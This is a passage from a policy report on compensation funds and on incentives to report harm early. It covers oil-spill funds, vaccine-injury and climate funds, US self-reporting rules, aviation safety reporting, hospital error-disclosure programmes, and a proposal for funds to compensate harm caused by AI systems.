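The owner's liability is capped at 4.51 million special drawing rights (about $6 million in March 2025) for a ship of up to 5,000 gross tons. The cap rises by 631 for each further ton, to a maximum of 89.77 million (about $119 million). For a tanker of 50,000 tons, it is 32.9 million (about $44 million). An owner loses the cap only if someone proves that the owner personally caused the damage on purpose, or recklessly and knowing that damage was probable.

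The second layer is the 1992 Fund, which had 123 member states at the end of 2025, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). It pays when the owner is exempt or cannot pay, or when the damage exceeds the cap. The first two layers together pay up to 203 million special drawing rights (about $270 million) per spill. The third layer, the Supplementary Fund, raises the total to 750 million special drawing rights (about $1 billion) for the 34 states that have chosen to join. No spill has needed it yet.

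The money comes from companies and public bodies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude and heavy fuel oil a year by sea in a member state. Governments owe nothing to the 1992 Fund unless they volunteer. The Fund's assembly estimates what it will need and sends each receiver an invoice. For 2024 it charged one levy for administration and smaller payments and three for particular spills, about 4.2 pence a tonne in all. A refinery receiving ten million tonnes a year would have paid roughly £421,000. Its invoice would have been the same no matter who spilled the oil or how late the spill was reported.

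Shipowners also reimburse part of what the funds pay under two voluntary agreements. For small tankers, they cover the 1992 Fund's payments up to 20 million special drawing rights, and they would cover half of anything the Supplementary Fund paid.

### The Hebei Spirit: twelve years of claims

On 7 December 2007 a crane barge hit the tanker Hebei Spirit, which was anchored off South Korea's west coast, and about 10,900 tonnes of crude oil escaped. The ship measured 146,848 gross tons (IOPC Funds, 2012), so the highest cap applied, about 186.8 billion won. South Korea belonged to the 1992 Fund but had not joined the Supplementary Fund (Interspill, *Current IOPC Fund Issues*), so compensation for all victims together was limited to 321.6 billion won.

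Claimants wanted thirteen times as much. By August 2012 a Korean court had received 127,483 claims, and in January 2013 it valued the losses at 738 billion won, according to IOPC Funds (2014). The final awards were lower still. IOPC Funds (2019) reported that 59,597 claims had succeeded and 67,886 had failed:

| Hebei Spirit | Billion won |
|---|---|
| Claimed | 4,227.0 |
| Awarded | 432.9 |
| Paid by the owner's insurer | 186.8 |
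| Paid by the 1992 Fund | 134.8 |
| Awarded but above the limit | 111.3 |

Nobody knew at first how much the successful claims would total, so the Fund paid only part of each assessed loss. Paying the first claimants in full might have left nothing for the last. A document the IOPC Funds uploaded in 2019 shows that the Director proposed keeping payments at 35 per cent, and the rate later reached 60 per cent. The Fund paid its share to the Korean government, which had compensated victims itself and taken over their claims. TradeWinds reported that the payments took about twelve years to complete.

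The Supplementary Fund would have raised the limit to nearly 1,190 billion won at the same exchange rate, more than enough to pay every award in full. South Korea joined it after the spill, according to Riviera.

### The Gulfstream: a barge without an owner

Everyone knew where the Hebei Spirit's oil had come from. In early February 2024 the Gulfstream, an unmanned barge built in 1974, capsized about 16 kilometres off Tobago while the tug Solo Creed was towing it, probably from Venezuela to Guyana. The tug sent no emergency call. Homan, the Fund's claims manager, writes in *Gulfstream, Trinidad & Tobago* that it immediately switched off its tracking signal and fled. An estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil escaped and fouled about 15 kilometres of Tobago's coast. Three weeks later traces reached Bonaire, a Dutch island some 800 kilometres away.

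According to ITOPF's *GULFSTREAM, Trinidad and Tobago, 2024*, it was unclear at first whether the conventions covered an unpowered barge with no known owner or insurer. But the barge met the conventions' definition of a ship, and tests showed that the oil was persistent. In April 2024 member states authorised payments up to the full limit of 203 million special drawing rights. The Fund paid even though companies in Trinidad and Tobago had contributed nothing since the country's refinery closed in 2018, as its energy minister told EnergyNow, and its parliament had not written the conventions into domestic law.

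The barge's true owner was still unknown on 6 March 2026, according to IOPC Funds (2026). Tanzania, where the tug had been registered, named a company in Guyana as the tug's owner at the time of registration. Angola detained the tug in May 2024 for entering restricted zones around its oil fields, and lawyers for Trinidad and Tobago obtained an arrest order in Luanda. The tug escaped shortly before November 2024 and had still not been found by 6 March 2026.

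By that date the Fund had received 357 claims for $48.5 million, assessed 306 of them and paid TT$60.6 million (about $8.9 million). The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian explained that claimants do not have to say who was to blame, but they need invoices, accounts or other proof of their losses, and their right to compensation lapses after three years. The Fund expected to keep paying until March 2027.

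The Fund paid faster after a spill in Singapore in June 2024, when a dredger hit the bunker tanker Marine Honour. Malay Mail (2025) reported that within about sixteen months the Fund had paid S$26.9 million of the S$72.5 million claimed. That is 37 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the Gulfstream after twenty-five months. The Gulfstream's missing owner may not explain the difference, since the claims covered different kinds of work, including pumping out and removing a wreck in Tobago.

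The Fund can pay even when nobody identifies the ship. After tar from an unknown source washed up on Israel's coast in February 2021, the Fund levied £7 million for the claims. Victims must still prove that the oil came from a vessel built or adapted to carry oil in bulk, so the Fund does not cover leaks from pipelines or drilling platforms.

### Who has a reason to speak up?

The Gulfstream's owner saved money by disappearing. An insured owner would have had to pay the first TT$39.9 million, about two-thirds of what the Fund had paid by March 2026. An insured owner who had also signed the small-tanker agreement would have had to cover everything the Fund had paid. The Fund did not create this incentive, because an owner who can vanish would gain even more by doing so if there were no fund and victims could sue for everything. The crew may have had other reasons to flee, as the Fund's Director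 has questioned whether the cargo was legal.

A fund could make victims less eager to find the polluter, since they are paid either way. Trinidad and Tobago still hired lawyers in Angola and a satellite company to track the tug, although most of any money it recovered would have reduced the Fund's bill rather than its own losses. One determined government is not much evidence, but it shows that victims don't always stop looking for the polluter when a fund pays them.

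Governments have less to fear from giving a warning when a fund pays. Trinidad and Tobago did not risk a bill by telling the Netherlands that oil was drifting towards Bonaire, and the Fund paid for the cleanup there. The rules also encourage warnings by covering the cost of reasonable precautions even if no oil escapes, provided there was a grave and imminent threat.

Two years later, Trinidad and Tobago was the country accused of causing a spill. Its state oil company detected the spill in the Gulf of Paria on 1 May 2026, but the company and the government disclosed it only after Venezuela complained and demanded reparations about a week later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Venezuela warns of 'serious' environmental impact from oil spill* (2026). They said only ten barrels had escaped, but acknowledged that they had initially worried the oil would cross the border. Both countries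 belong to the 1992 Fund, but it would not pay if the oil came from a well or a pipeline.

The contrast fits the idea that a fund makes governments more open, but it is a poor test because the two cases differed in other ways. In 2024 Trinidad and Tobago was a victim and had every reason to publicise the spill. In 2026 officials may have thought ten barrels too little to mention, and relations with Venezuela were already bad. When Venezuela alleged a second, larger spill in June and reserved the right to seek a ruling on liability, Trinidad and Tobago sent out drones and asked for the coordinates, according to MarineLink's *Venezuela* (2026).

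### Vaccine injuries and climate damage

The oil system only postpones the question of blame, because the Fund pays first and can then pursue the owner. The scheme for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines went further, since applicants did not have to show that anyone had made a mistake. The World Health Organization set it up in 2021 for 92 low- and middle-income economies receiving vaccines through COVAX, a programme it helped lead. Applicants had to have been permanently impaired after receiving a COVAX vaccine, or be claiming for someone who had died after receiving one. They also needed medical evidence that the vaccine or the way it was given was probably the cause.

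Payments were twelve times the country's annual output per person, adjusted for the severity of the injury. The payment for a death would be about $12,000 where output per person was $1,000, and $60,000 where it was $5,000. This made the cost predictable, but the payment for the same injury varied between countries. Donors paid for the scheme through a small charge on each dose.

Anyone who accepted a payment had to give up the right to sue over the injury. Those who refused could still go to court, but governments receiving the vaccines had agreed to indemnify the manufacturers, so the claimant's own government might have ended up paying. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a paper on compensation for AI harm, argues that such schemes gave victims a quick route to payment, even in countries with weak courts, while letting manufacturers supply vaccines without the threat of lawsuits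 across the world. But when a victim settles, there is no trial in which the manufacturer might have to disclose what it knew.

Climate negotiators removed blame in a different way. Article 8 of the 2015 Paris Agreement recognises "loss and damage", the harm from climate change that countries cannot avoid or adapt to, but under the decision adopting the Agreement, Article 8 provides no basis for liability or compensation. Several Pacific island states declared on joining that they kept their rights under the law of state responsibility. In its 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice agreed that the climate treaties do not displace that law. Like the footnote in the 1979 air pollution convention, the Paris decision keeps liability out of the treaty without cancelling claims under other law.

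Having ruled out liability, governments agreed in 2022 to create a fund for loss and damage and launched it in Dubai a year later. Contributions are voluntary. Developing countries can apply without showing which emitter caused their losses, and they don't have to waive any claims to receive money. By the end of 2025, governments had pledged somewhat under $800 million and paid about half of it. The fund opened its first call for projects, worth $250 million, in November 2025, with the first approvals due in 2026. The economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino estimated in 2018 that loss and damage in developing countries could reach $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030.

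The refusal to assign blame probably helped rich countries accept the loss and damage fund, but it also left nobody obliged to pay into it. Oil importers, by contrast, are legally required to pay their invoices. The United States left the loss and damage fund's board in March 2025.

### Four choices in designing a fund

| | 1992 oil fund | COVAX scheme | Loss and damage fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays in | Oil importers, by tonnage | Donors, by dose | Governments that volunteer |
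| What claimants must show | Oil from a tanker, and the size of the loss | That the vaccine probably caused a serious injury | A loss linked to climate change, but no particular culprit |
| Claims against a wrongdoer | Pass to the fund | Given up on accepting payment | Unaffected |
| Extra charge for a late warning | None | None | None |

The last row matters most for warnings. Suppose that announcing a leak would cost a government 20 in lost exports. If a fund pays the victims whether or not the government warns them, the government saves 20 by keeping quiet, however much harm its silence does. Adding a surcharge to its contribution for late notice would remove that incentive only if the surcharge multiplied by the chance of being found out exceeded 20. The surcharge would have to exceed 200 if that chance were one in ten, or 40 if it were one in two. The fund could instead reimburse some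 of the export losses of a government that warns early, which would encourage warnings even if nobody could have traced the leak.

In the oil system, a surcharge on contributions would punish refineries that had no part in the spill. It would make more sense to remove the liability cap for an owner who conceals a spill. The Convention does not do this expressly, although a claimant might argue that failing to raise the alarm was reckless. The claimant would have to prove that the owner was personally involved, and losing the cap would make little difference to an owner nobody can find.

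### Moral hazard, shortfalls and lost accountability

A fund may encourage carelessness if polluters know that others will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. The first layer partly addresses this for properly insured tankers, because the owner's insurer always pays first and can charge a careless owner more. This safeguard doesn't cover ships outside the insurance system. The Fund's Director has warned about uninsured, unsafe ships and the growing "dark fleet", a loose term for tankers that evade sanctions. If such ships cause more spills, law-abiding importers will pay for more of the damage.

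Funds can also run short. A levy after each spill avoids having to guess the cost in advance, but Hebei Spirit claimants still received reduced payments for years because the treaty capped the total. The Supplementary Fund largely solves that problem for states that join, but the loss and damage fund has no comparable backup.

The loss of accountability is harder to answer. Keeping the right to recover money from the wrongdoer helps in principle, but the Fund has found this right difficult to use. After the tanker Agia Zoni II sank near Athens in 2017, the Fund had to contest the distribution of the owner's money in court because Greek law had allowed only six months for filing claims (IOPC Funds, 2024). In the Gulfstream case, it has nobody to sue. In March 2025 it issued guidance on investigating spills where the cause, registration or insurance is unclear. An investigation can establish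 what happened even if no money is recovered, and a fund could require an honest account of the incident before paying a government's own claims. That would give the victim's government a reason to be candid, but it wouldn't give the polluter one.

### Tran's proposal for AI harm

Ha-Chi Tran, of the London School of Economics, argues that cross-border harm from AI systems will be hard to litigate because developers in one country release models that companies in others adapt and sell. A victim may be unable to tell which of them introduced the fault. Tran therefore suggests combining strict liability, compensation funds, risk-sharing between countries and, where it fits, channelling. One model is the layered system of the nuclear conventions.

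Tran does not design an institution, and describes the work as conceptual. The obstacles in the paper are serious:

- Governments would have to agree on which AI incidents qualify and how much cover each kind needs.
- A reactor has one operator with a large balance sheet, but the company closest to an AI victim may be a start-up that could not pay.
- High compulsory insurance could shut out poorer countries, while letting each country set its own level would leave victims unequally protected.
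- Slow harms, such as bias or damage to a culture, are hard to price or attribute.
- Rivalry between the United States and China makes any joint fund difficult to negotiate.

Tran is also wary of backing a fund with public money. Vaccination benefits everyone, but private firms develop most AI for profit, so the public might bear the losses while the firms keep the gains. Governments could then compete to regulate less. Tran reports more support for state backing where a government is closely involved in the risky activity or benefits from it directly.

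The oil system avoids much of this objection because the industry pays. Oil importers can be charged by the tonne, and an AI fund would need an equally simple measure, perhaps a firm's revenue or the computing power it uses. Like tonnage, neither tracks risk well. The rule on proof would be harder to copy. Chemists can show that a beach is covered in fuel oil even when the ship has gone, but the victim of an intrusion may not be able to show that an AI system was involved. An AI fund that paid for harm by unidentified attackers would have to decide how much doubt to accept, and a developer that stayed silent would make that decision harder.

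## Do immunity and lower penalties bring earlier reports?

The 1992 oil fund charges its contributors the same whether a spiller called for help at once or fled. The United States never joined that fund, and its law gives a spiller who reports limited protection against prosecutors using the report, while one who stays silent can go to prison and lose the cap on its liability. American regulators also reduce fines for companies that confess to other violations and waive penalties for pilots who report mistakes. Economists and lawyers have studied some of these rules for more than twenty years, so there is better evidence about them than about any treaty.

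### The duty to report an oil spill

Congress made spillers report themselves because federal staff could not watch 26,000 bodies of navigable water and the sea up to 50 miles offshore, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Water Act's Oil Spill Notification Rule Survives Constitutional Challenges* (1976) explained. The Clean Water Act rule, now in the U.S. Code's *Oil and hazardous substance liability*, requires anyone in charge of a ship or installation to notify the federal government immediately on learning of a harmful discharge of oil or another hazardous substance. Failing to do so is a crime. The federal agency must then immediately alert any American state the spill is likely to affect, much as the country where an incident starts is supposed to warn its neighbours.

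In return, the person who reports gets use immunity, a promise that prosecutors will not use the report as evidence against that person except to prosecute perjury or a false statement.

The promise used to be wider. In *United States v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1972), the government had based a criminal charge on facts it found by following up the company's own notice. It admitted that the immunity would normally rule this out, but argued that the immunity did not extend to a corporate owner. The appeals court sided with Mobil. Congress took the government's side eighteen years later in the Oil Pollution Act, which it passed after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska:

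| | Before 1990 | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has immunity | Any person in charge, including a company | Only a natural person |
| What prosecutors may not use | The report, and evidence they found by following it up | The report itself |
| Maximum prison term for not reporting | One year | Five years |

Congress therefore reduced the reward for reporting and increased the penalty for failing to report. The effect on how fast people report would be hard to isolate because the same Act also changed the rules on liability, planning and cleanup.

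### Ward's $500 penalty

Use immunity never covered fines that the law classes as civil. Oil escaped from a pit at L. O. Ward's drilling site near Enid, Oklahoma, on about 23 March 1975 and reached a creek. Ward reported the spill to the regulator on 2 April. The Coast Guard fined him $500, which a trial judge later halved because Ward had worked hard at the cleanup. Ward argued that fining him for a spill he had been forced to report violated his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

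In *United States v. Ward* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one that fining Ward for an oil spill he was required to report did not violate his right against self-incrimination. That right applies only in criminal cases, and Congress had called the fine a civil penalty. The majority required "the clearest proof" before treating the fine as criminal, and thought it resembled ordinary damages more than punishment. Ward also had immunity, so his report could not be used against him in a criminal case.

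Ward objected that his duty to report produced the evidence used to make him pay, and a government might object to warning its neighbours for the same reason. American law protected people who reported from prison but still made them pay. It didn't need to offer more generous terms because reporting was compulsory. A government that can choose whether to send a warning is in a stronger position than Ward was, because it can stay silent if the terms are poor.

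### Losing the cap for keeping quiet

The U.S. Code limits what the owner of a ship or installation owes for a spill. The owner loses that limit if it knows or has reason to know of the spill and does not report it as the law requires, or if it refuses to help with the cleanup. The international oil conventions have no express rule of this kind.

The case of the container ship Bermuda Islander shows how the rule works. Early on 25 April 2006, the ship leaked fuel oil into Delaware Bay while taking on ballast water. At about one o'clock, the river pilot on board heard a deckhand tell the captain that there was oil on the deck. The captain told the deckhand to plug the drains, and the ship sailed on towards Bermuda. The chief mate filled in a spill report at six but did not know whether anyone had sent it.

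A tug's crew noticed the oil. The Coast Guard sent a helicopter and took samples from five other ships that had passed through. New Jersey closed 90 per cent of its oyster beds as a precaution. On the morning of 26 April, about 32 hours after the conversation on the bridge, the pilot telephoned the Coast Guard. Less than three hours later, a representative of the ship's insurer called to say that the ship might be involved, and a laboratory matched the oil to the ship.

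The ship's liability was capped at $2,289,000. Its owner, manager and insurer asked the government's oil spill fund to reimburse $367,682 they had spent above the cap. The fund's managers refused because nobody on the ship's side had reported the spill, according to the National Pollution Funds Center's *Claim Summary / Determination Form* (2010). The Coast Guard had also imposed $10,000 in fines.

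Losing the cap therefore added about 16 per cent to a bill of $2.3 million. If the cleanup had cost $2 million, losing the cap would have added nothing, because the bill would have been below it. The rule is severe only for spills that cost more than the cap, which are also the spills where an early warning is most useful. Its weakness is that the captain, deciding in the middle of the night, could not have known what the cleanup would cost and would not have paid for it himself. The threat of prison is aimed at people in his position. The Coast Guard learned which ship to suspect from a phone call by a pilot who had nothing to lose by reporting.

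### The audit policy

Most breaches of environmental law are less visible than a spill. A factory may lack a permit or have failed to file a form for years. Since the mid-1990s the Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA, has offered lower penalties to companies that find such violations themselves and disclose them. The current version dates from 2000, and its nine conditions are as follows:

1. The company found the violation through an audit or a system for managing compliance.
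2. It was not merely doing monitoring that the law required.
3. It told the agency in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if another law sets a shorter time.
4. It did so before a regulator or an informant would probably have exposed the violation.
5. It corrected the violation, in most cases within 60 days.
6. It took steps to prevent a repeat.
7. It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that site within three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites within five.
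8. The violation did not cause serious actual harm, may not have presented an imminent and substantial danger, and did not break the terms of an order.
9. It cooperated.

A civil penalty has two parts, one for the gravity of the violation and one for the money the company saved by breaking the law. A company that meets all nine conditions pays nothing for gravity, and one that meets all but the first gets 75 per cent off that part. The EPA will also not recommend criminally prosecuting the company. It can still collect the savings in every case, but may waive them if they are insignificant, according to Mondaq's *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*.

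Keeping that right greatly affects who benefits. Suppose one company saved $1,000 by never filing a form about its chemicals, another saved $300,000 by never installing a treatment unit, and the agency would collect those savings in full.

| | Form not filed | Treatment unit not installed |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for gravity | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Savings | $1,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost if caught | $21,000 | $400,000 |
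| Cost of disclosing, all nine conditions met | $1,000 | $300,000 |
| Chance of being caught above which disclosing is cheaper | 5% | 75% |

With the 75 per cent reduction, the thresholds rise to 29 and 81 per cent. The second company must also buy the treatment unit within about 60 days of discovering the problem, so it has even less reason to come forward than the table shows. Keeping the savings out of the discount makes sense, because otherwise breaking the law and confessing would be cheaper than obeying it. But it also means the policy does little to encourage companies to report violations that saved them a lot of money.

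Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations disclosed under the policy with those that the agency's inspectors caught. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and more often a failure to report or keep records than an illegal emission. They concluded that the agency's claims of success were based on small cases. The eighth condition explains part of this pattern because it excludes cases of serious harm. Companies careful enough to audit themselves may also have fewer serious violations to find.

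The policy was never meant for emergencies. A company with a leaking tank has to report it immediately under other laws, and the policy does not lower its penalty if the leak does serious harm.

### Who confesses, and what happens next

Short and Toffel, in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), assembled data on disclosures under the policy to find out what makes plants disclose. Plants were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them, and also if they had immunity for what they disclosed. This is the best evidence that immunity brings in more reports, and it is also evidence that immunity works alongside enforcement rather than replacing it.

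Disclosing a violation can lead to fewer inspections as well as a smaller fine. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, found that plants that disclosed violations of American hazardous waste rules were less likely to be inspected afterwards, and that plants with poor records benefited more than those with good ones. Plants that were inspected often were also more likely to disclose, so she suspected that some disclose minor violations to keep inspectors away.

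Toffel and Short reached a more positive conclusion in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011). They too found that regulators shifted attention away from companies that disclosed, but those companies went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance, so on average the regulators had not been misled. The two findings are compatible, since a few plants can exploit the policy while most do not. Neither study could assign companies to disclose at random. A company that volunteers may have just hired a better manager and might have improved without any policy.

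These studies have a larger gap as evidence about warnings. They count disclosures, inspections and violations, but do not measure how many days sooner regulators learned of a danger or how much harm that prevented. More reports are useful, but late ones would not have helped people downstream of the Sandoz fire.

The policy still operates, but the agency's approach to enforcement has changed. In December 2025 Pritzlaff, its acting head of enforcement, issued a memorandum, *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*, directing staff to prefer the quickest and cheapest route to compliance and to use incentives for audits and self-disclosure, according to Sidley's *EPA Memo Emphasizes “Compliance First” Enforcement Approach* (2025). Six months later, Mondaq's *EPA Puts Compliance First* (2026) predicted that civil enforcement would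 begin, and often end, with cooperation. Aldhous's *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (2026) reported that critics see a retreat that will damage public health.

If the critics are right, companies should also disclose fewer of their own violations. Suppose the company that never filed its form thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of being caught. Staying silent costs it $2,100 on average, and disclosing costs $1,000. If inspections become rarer and the chance falls to 2 per cent, staying silent costs only $420, so the company no longer has a financial reason to disclose, even though the discount is the same.

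### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by setting up a reporting scheme. Pilots did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports.

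NASA removes the names from pilots' reports before sharing them, and the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone. When the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it may still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence, and NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

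A 2014 European Union regulation set up a broader scheme. Pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers must report certain events within 72 hours, and their employers then have another 72 hours to tell the national authority. Governments may not use the reports to attribute blame or liability. They also may not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they know about only because someone reported them, although national criminal law can override this. The scheme does not protect wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

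In 2001 Denmark guaranteed air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment if they reported incidents promptly, and made it an offence not to report. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The number of incidents had plainly not risen sixtyfold, so most had previously gone unreported. Because Denmark introduced immunity and the new offence together, the figures don't show how much immunity alone would have achieved. They also don't show whether the gravest incidents were reported sooner.

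Both the American and the European schemes are most generous for incidents that would be least likely to come to light without a report. The authorities would learn of a crash anyway, but not of a misread instruction that harmed nobody. The same reasoning suggests that states would gain most from immunity for near-accidents, such as the one that the operator of Japan's Shika plant hid, because there would be no victims to object to the reporter escaping payment.

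### Could one government promise this to another?

Even within one country, a promise of leniency covers only what the body making it controls. Congress can forbid federal prosecutors to use a report, and a judge will enforce the ban. The EPA can decline to collect its own fines. Many American states give companies immunity for violations they find in their own audits, but this usually does not stop the federal government from enforcing its own law, according to Mondaq's *Environmental Self-Audits*. The EPA's policy is also discretionary, so a new administration can make it less generous.

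Between countries, the government of the affected state would have to make the promise. It could bind itself by signing a treaty or making a public declaration, since the International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France's public statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests were legally binding. From the 1920s on, international judges have also disregarded concessions that governments make while negotiating a settlement, but that rule would not protect a warning sent on the first night, because a warning is not an offer to settle.

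A promise from one affected state would not bind the others. Canada could have promised not to quote Soviet notes about Cosmos 954, but if debris had also fallen in Alaska, the United States could have quoted them. Only a treaty that all the likely victims had joined would solve this.

The governments would then have to choose between the American law from before 1990 and the law since. A promise not to quote the warning itself would be easy to give but would offer little protection, because a neighbour that knows what happened, when and where can gather its own evidence. A promise that also covered evidence the neighbour gathered afterwards would do much more to reassure a nervous government. But the affected state would give up using its own air measurements, and the two sides would argue about which ones it would have taken without the warning. I would be surprised if many governments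 signed such a promise.

A government can't be jailed for staying silent, so the part of American law that would transfer best to states is the loss of a liability cap for failing to report. A treaty could limit what a state owes for harm that it warned of promptly, and remove the limit if it gave no warning. This would only influence a state that expected a tribunal with jurisdiction to make it pay, and West Germany had no such tribunal to go to after Chernobyl.

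A government does not need a treaty to protect its own people from punishment for reporting an incident. Staff who fear punishment or blame can delay a warning before it reaches a minister, as epidemiologists surveyed in the Asia-Pacific region reported. A law like Denmark's would let a laboratory technician or plant engineer tell the ministry at once, regardless of what the ministry then decided to tell other countries.

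It is harder to protect those who report from claims by private victims. American use immunity applies only in criminal cases, so the oyster growers of Delaware Bay could have cited a report from the Bermuda Islander's captain in a claim for damages. Once a company has paid certain federal penalties, citizens cannot sue it for further penalties. Some companies may now try to use lenient federal action to block such suits, according to Mondaq's *Navigating EPA's New Enforcement Playbook*. Neither rule stops an injured person from claiming compensation.

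Governments can extinguish their citizens' claims against a foreign state. In 1981 the United States ended its nationals' lawsuits against Iran as part of the agreement that freed the American hostages in Tehran, and the Supreme Court upheld this. But the claimants could instead take their claims to a tribunal in The Hague, with awards paid from a fund of Iranian money. A government that gave up its farmers' claims to encourage a neighbour to report incidents would probably have to compensate the farmers itself.

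A narrower law could let victims keep their claims but stop courts from admitting a foreign government's warning as evidence. Victims would then have to prove their case by other means, which is feasible for a radioactive cloud but much harder for a brief leak into a busy river. Each country's parliament would have to pass such a law. When the Italian farmer sued the Soviet Union over Chernobyl, for example, a promise from the Italian government to the Soviet government would not by itself have changed what evidence an Italian judge could admit.

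## What happens when hospitals admit errors and offer payment?

A state that warns another state of danger is more like a hospital admitting an error to a patient than a captain reporting an oil spill in American waters to the Coast Guard, because the state and the hospital are both telling someone who may bring a claim against them. In *Medical apology laws don’t reduce malpractice lawsuits*, the psychiatrist Lesaca (2026) recalls that American doctors were long told not to guess, admit fault or apologise after treatment went badly. Since 1987 some hospitals have instead admitted errors, apologised and offered money, and researchers have studied what happened to the claims against them.

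### From the ward to the offer

The practice began at the Veterans Affairs Medical Center in Lexington, Kentucky, which had lost two large malpractice cases in the mid-1980s. A small team started to review incidents that might lead to lawsuits and found that in one of them a medication error had killed the patient. The family would probably never have found out, according to *John M. Eisenberg Patient Safety Awards. Advocacy* (2002). The team told them anyway and offered to help them apply for a settlement. In 1987 the hospital made it policy to disclose all errors.

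Hospitals now call such schemes communication-and-resolution programmes. The best documented is at the University of Michigan's health system, which began its programme in July 2001. Before then it had usually passed each claim to a defence lawyer. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error*, describe what it does instead:

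1. Somebody reports an injury to the hospital's risk managers. It may be an employee, the patient, a relative or the patient's lawyer.
2. A risk manager with clinical experience investigates, and stays in touch with the patient while the facts come in.
3. The hospital tells the patient what it has concluded.
4. If the care fell short, the hospital admits fault, apologises and offers compensation.
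5. If it finds no error, it explains why, and it fights any lawsuit that follows.

Many cases never reach the fourth step. At Erlanger, a hospital group in Chattanooga, Tennessee, 65 per cent of the adverse events that staff reported involved no medical error, according to Insurance Journal (2018).

Michigan's health system generally settles in its own name, so its doctors rarely appear in the national database of malpractice payments. It also owns the company that insures it. The people who decide whether to admit an error therefore don't have to persuade an outside insurer or a surgeon afraid of being listed.

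### What happened to claims and costs

Kraman and Hamm (1999), in *Risk management*, published the first results from Lexington. They compared its liability payments from 1990 to 1996 with those of 35 similar veterans' hospitals, and it paid less than all but six, according to California Healthline's *MEDICAL MISTAKES*. So volunteering its errors did not bankrupt the hospital. But Lexington was unusual, because suing a veterans' hospital means suing the federal government, under a law that allows no jury and no punitive damages.

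Michigan faced ordinary malpractice suits, including jury trials of its doctors. Kachalia and colleagues compared its claims before July 2001 with those after February 2003, when the programme was fully running:

| University of Michigan, monthly averages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
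| Compensation per $1,000 of operating revenue | $16.64 | $6.90 |
| Legal costs per $1,000 of operating revenue | $2.26 | $0.88 |

After the programme started in 2001, the median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95. The clearest change was a drop in lawsuits. Claims that never became lawsuits also fell, from 4.90 to 3.77, but that drop could be due to chance.

In Michigan, almost nine-tenths of the saving came from paying patients less, though advocates often stress the savings on lawyers. The health system paid about 53 claims a year before the programme and 32 a year after it started. Kachalia and colleagues suggest that the number may have fallen because staff injured fewer people, because an honest explanation satisfied some patients, or because the hospital refused to settle weak claims. They also acknowledge that staff may not have disclosed every error.

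The study had no comparison group, and reported claims were falling across Michigan from 2000 to 2007. The state had capped some damages in 1994 and begun to require six months' notice before a suit. As a partial substitute for a comparison group, the health system checked its costs against its own actuaries' forecast. Costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39 per cent lower than forecast, but a forecast based on a hospital's own past can't show what would have happened to a similar hospital without the programme.

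Later studies came closer to that comparison. Two Massachusetts hospital systems tracked 989 adverse events from 2013 to 2015. Only 5 per cent led to claims or lawsuits, and the median payment was $75,000, against $225,000 nationally for malpractice lawsuits, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership. Neither figure is strong evidence by itself. If two-thirds of the events involved no error, as at Erlanger, most of these patients had no claim to bring, and people who go to court tend to have worse injuries. A 2018 study in Health Affairs was stronger because it compared four Massachusetts hospitals with similar ones that had no programme. New claims and defence costs improved at some of the four, other measures didn't change significantly, and no hospital did worse.

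Erlanger reported stronger results after its programme began in 2009, with claims falling by 66 per cent and defence costs by 51 per cent. According to Johns Hopkins's Armstrong Institute, the average case took 8 months to resolve instead of 17. The institute notes that Erlanger's doctors are not hospital employees. A 2025 study compared a Tennessee hospital that had adopted a programme with the rest of the state. Lesaca reports that the study found the hospital had 42 per cent fewer claims and 58 per cent lower defence costs.

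Lesaca also summarises a 2026 review of studies in which lawsuit rates, settlement amounts, costs and resolution times either fell or stayed the same. The reviewers found the evidence limited, particularly on whether patients and their families were better off. The safest reading is that a hospital can run such a programme without paying more, but it is much less certain that the programme itself causes large savings.

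### The prediction of more claims

Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2007) had instead concluded that routine disclosure would bring more claims. Their paper, *Disclosure of medical injury to patients*, modelled the effect on litigation but did not settle how many more claims to expect. Mello later led the first Massachusetts study, according to HealthExec's *'Sorry' doesn’t mean they’ll sue*.

Few patients injured by negligence ever receive compensation, so disclosing errors can prompt more claims than it prevents. Suppose that errors injure 100 patients and that 10 of them would claim if the hospital told them nothing. If disclosure dissuades half of those 10 but prompts one in ten of the other 90 to claim, the hospital avoids 5 claims and gains 9, ending up with 14 instead of 10. With these proportions, disclosure reduces claims only if the share of would-be claimants it dissuades is more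 than nine times the share of other patients it prompts to claim.

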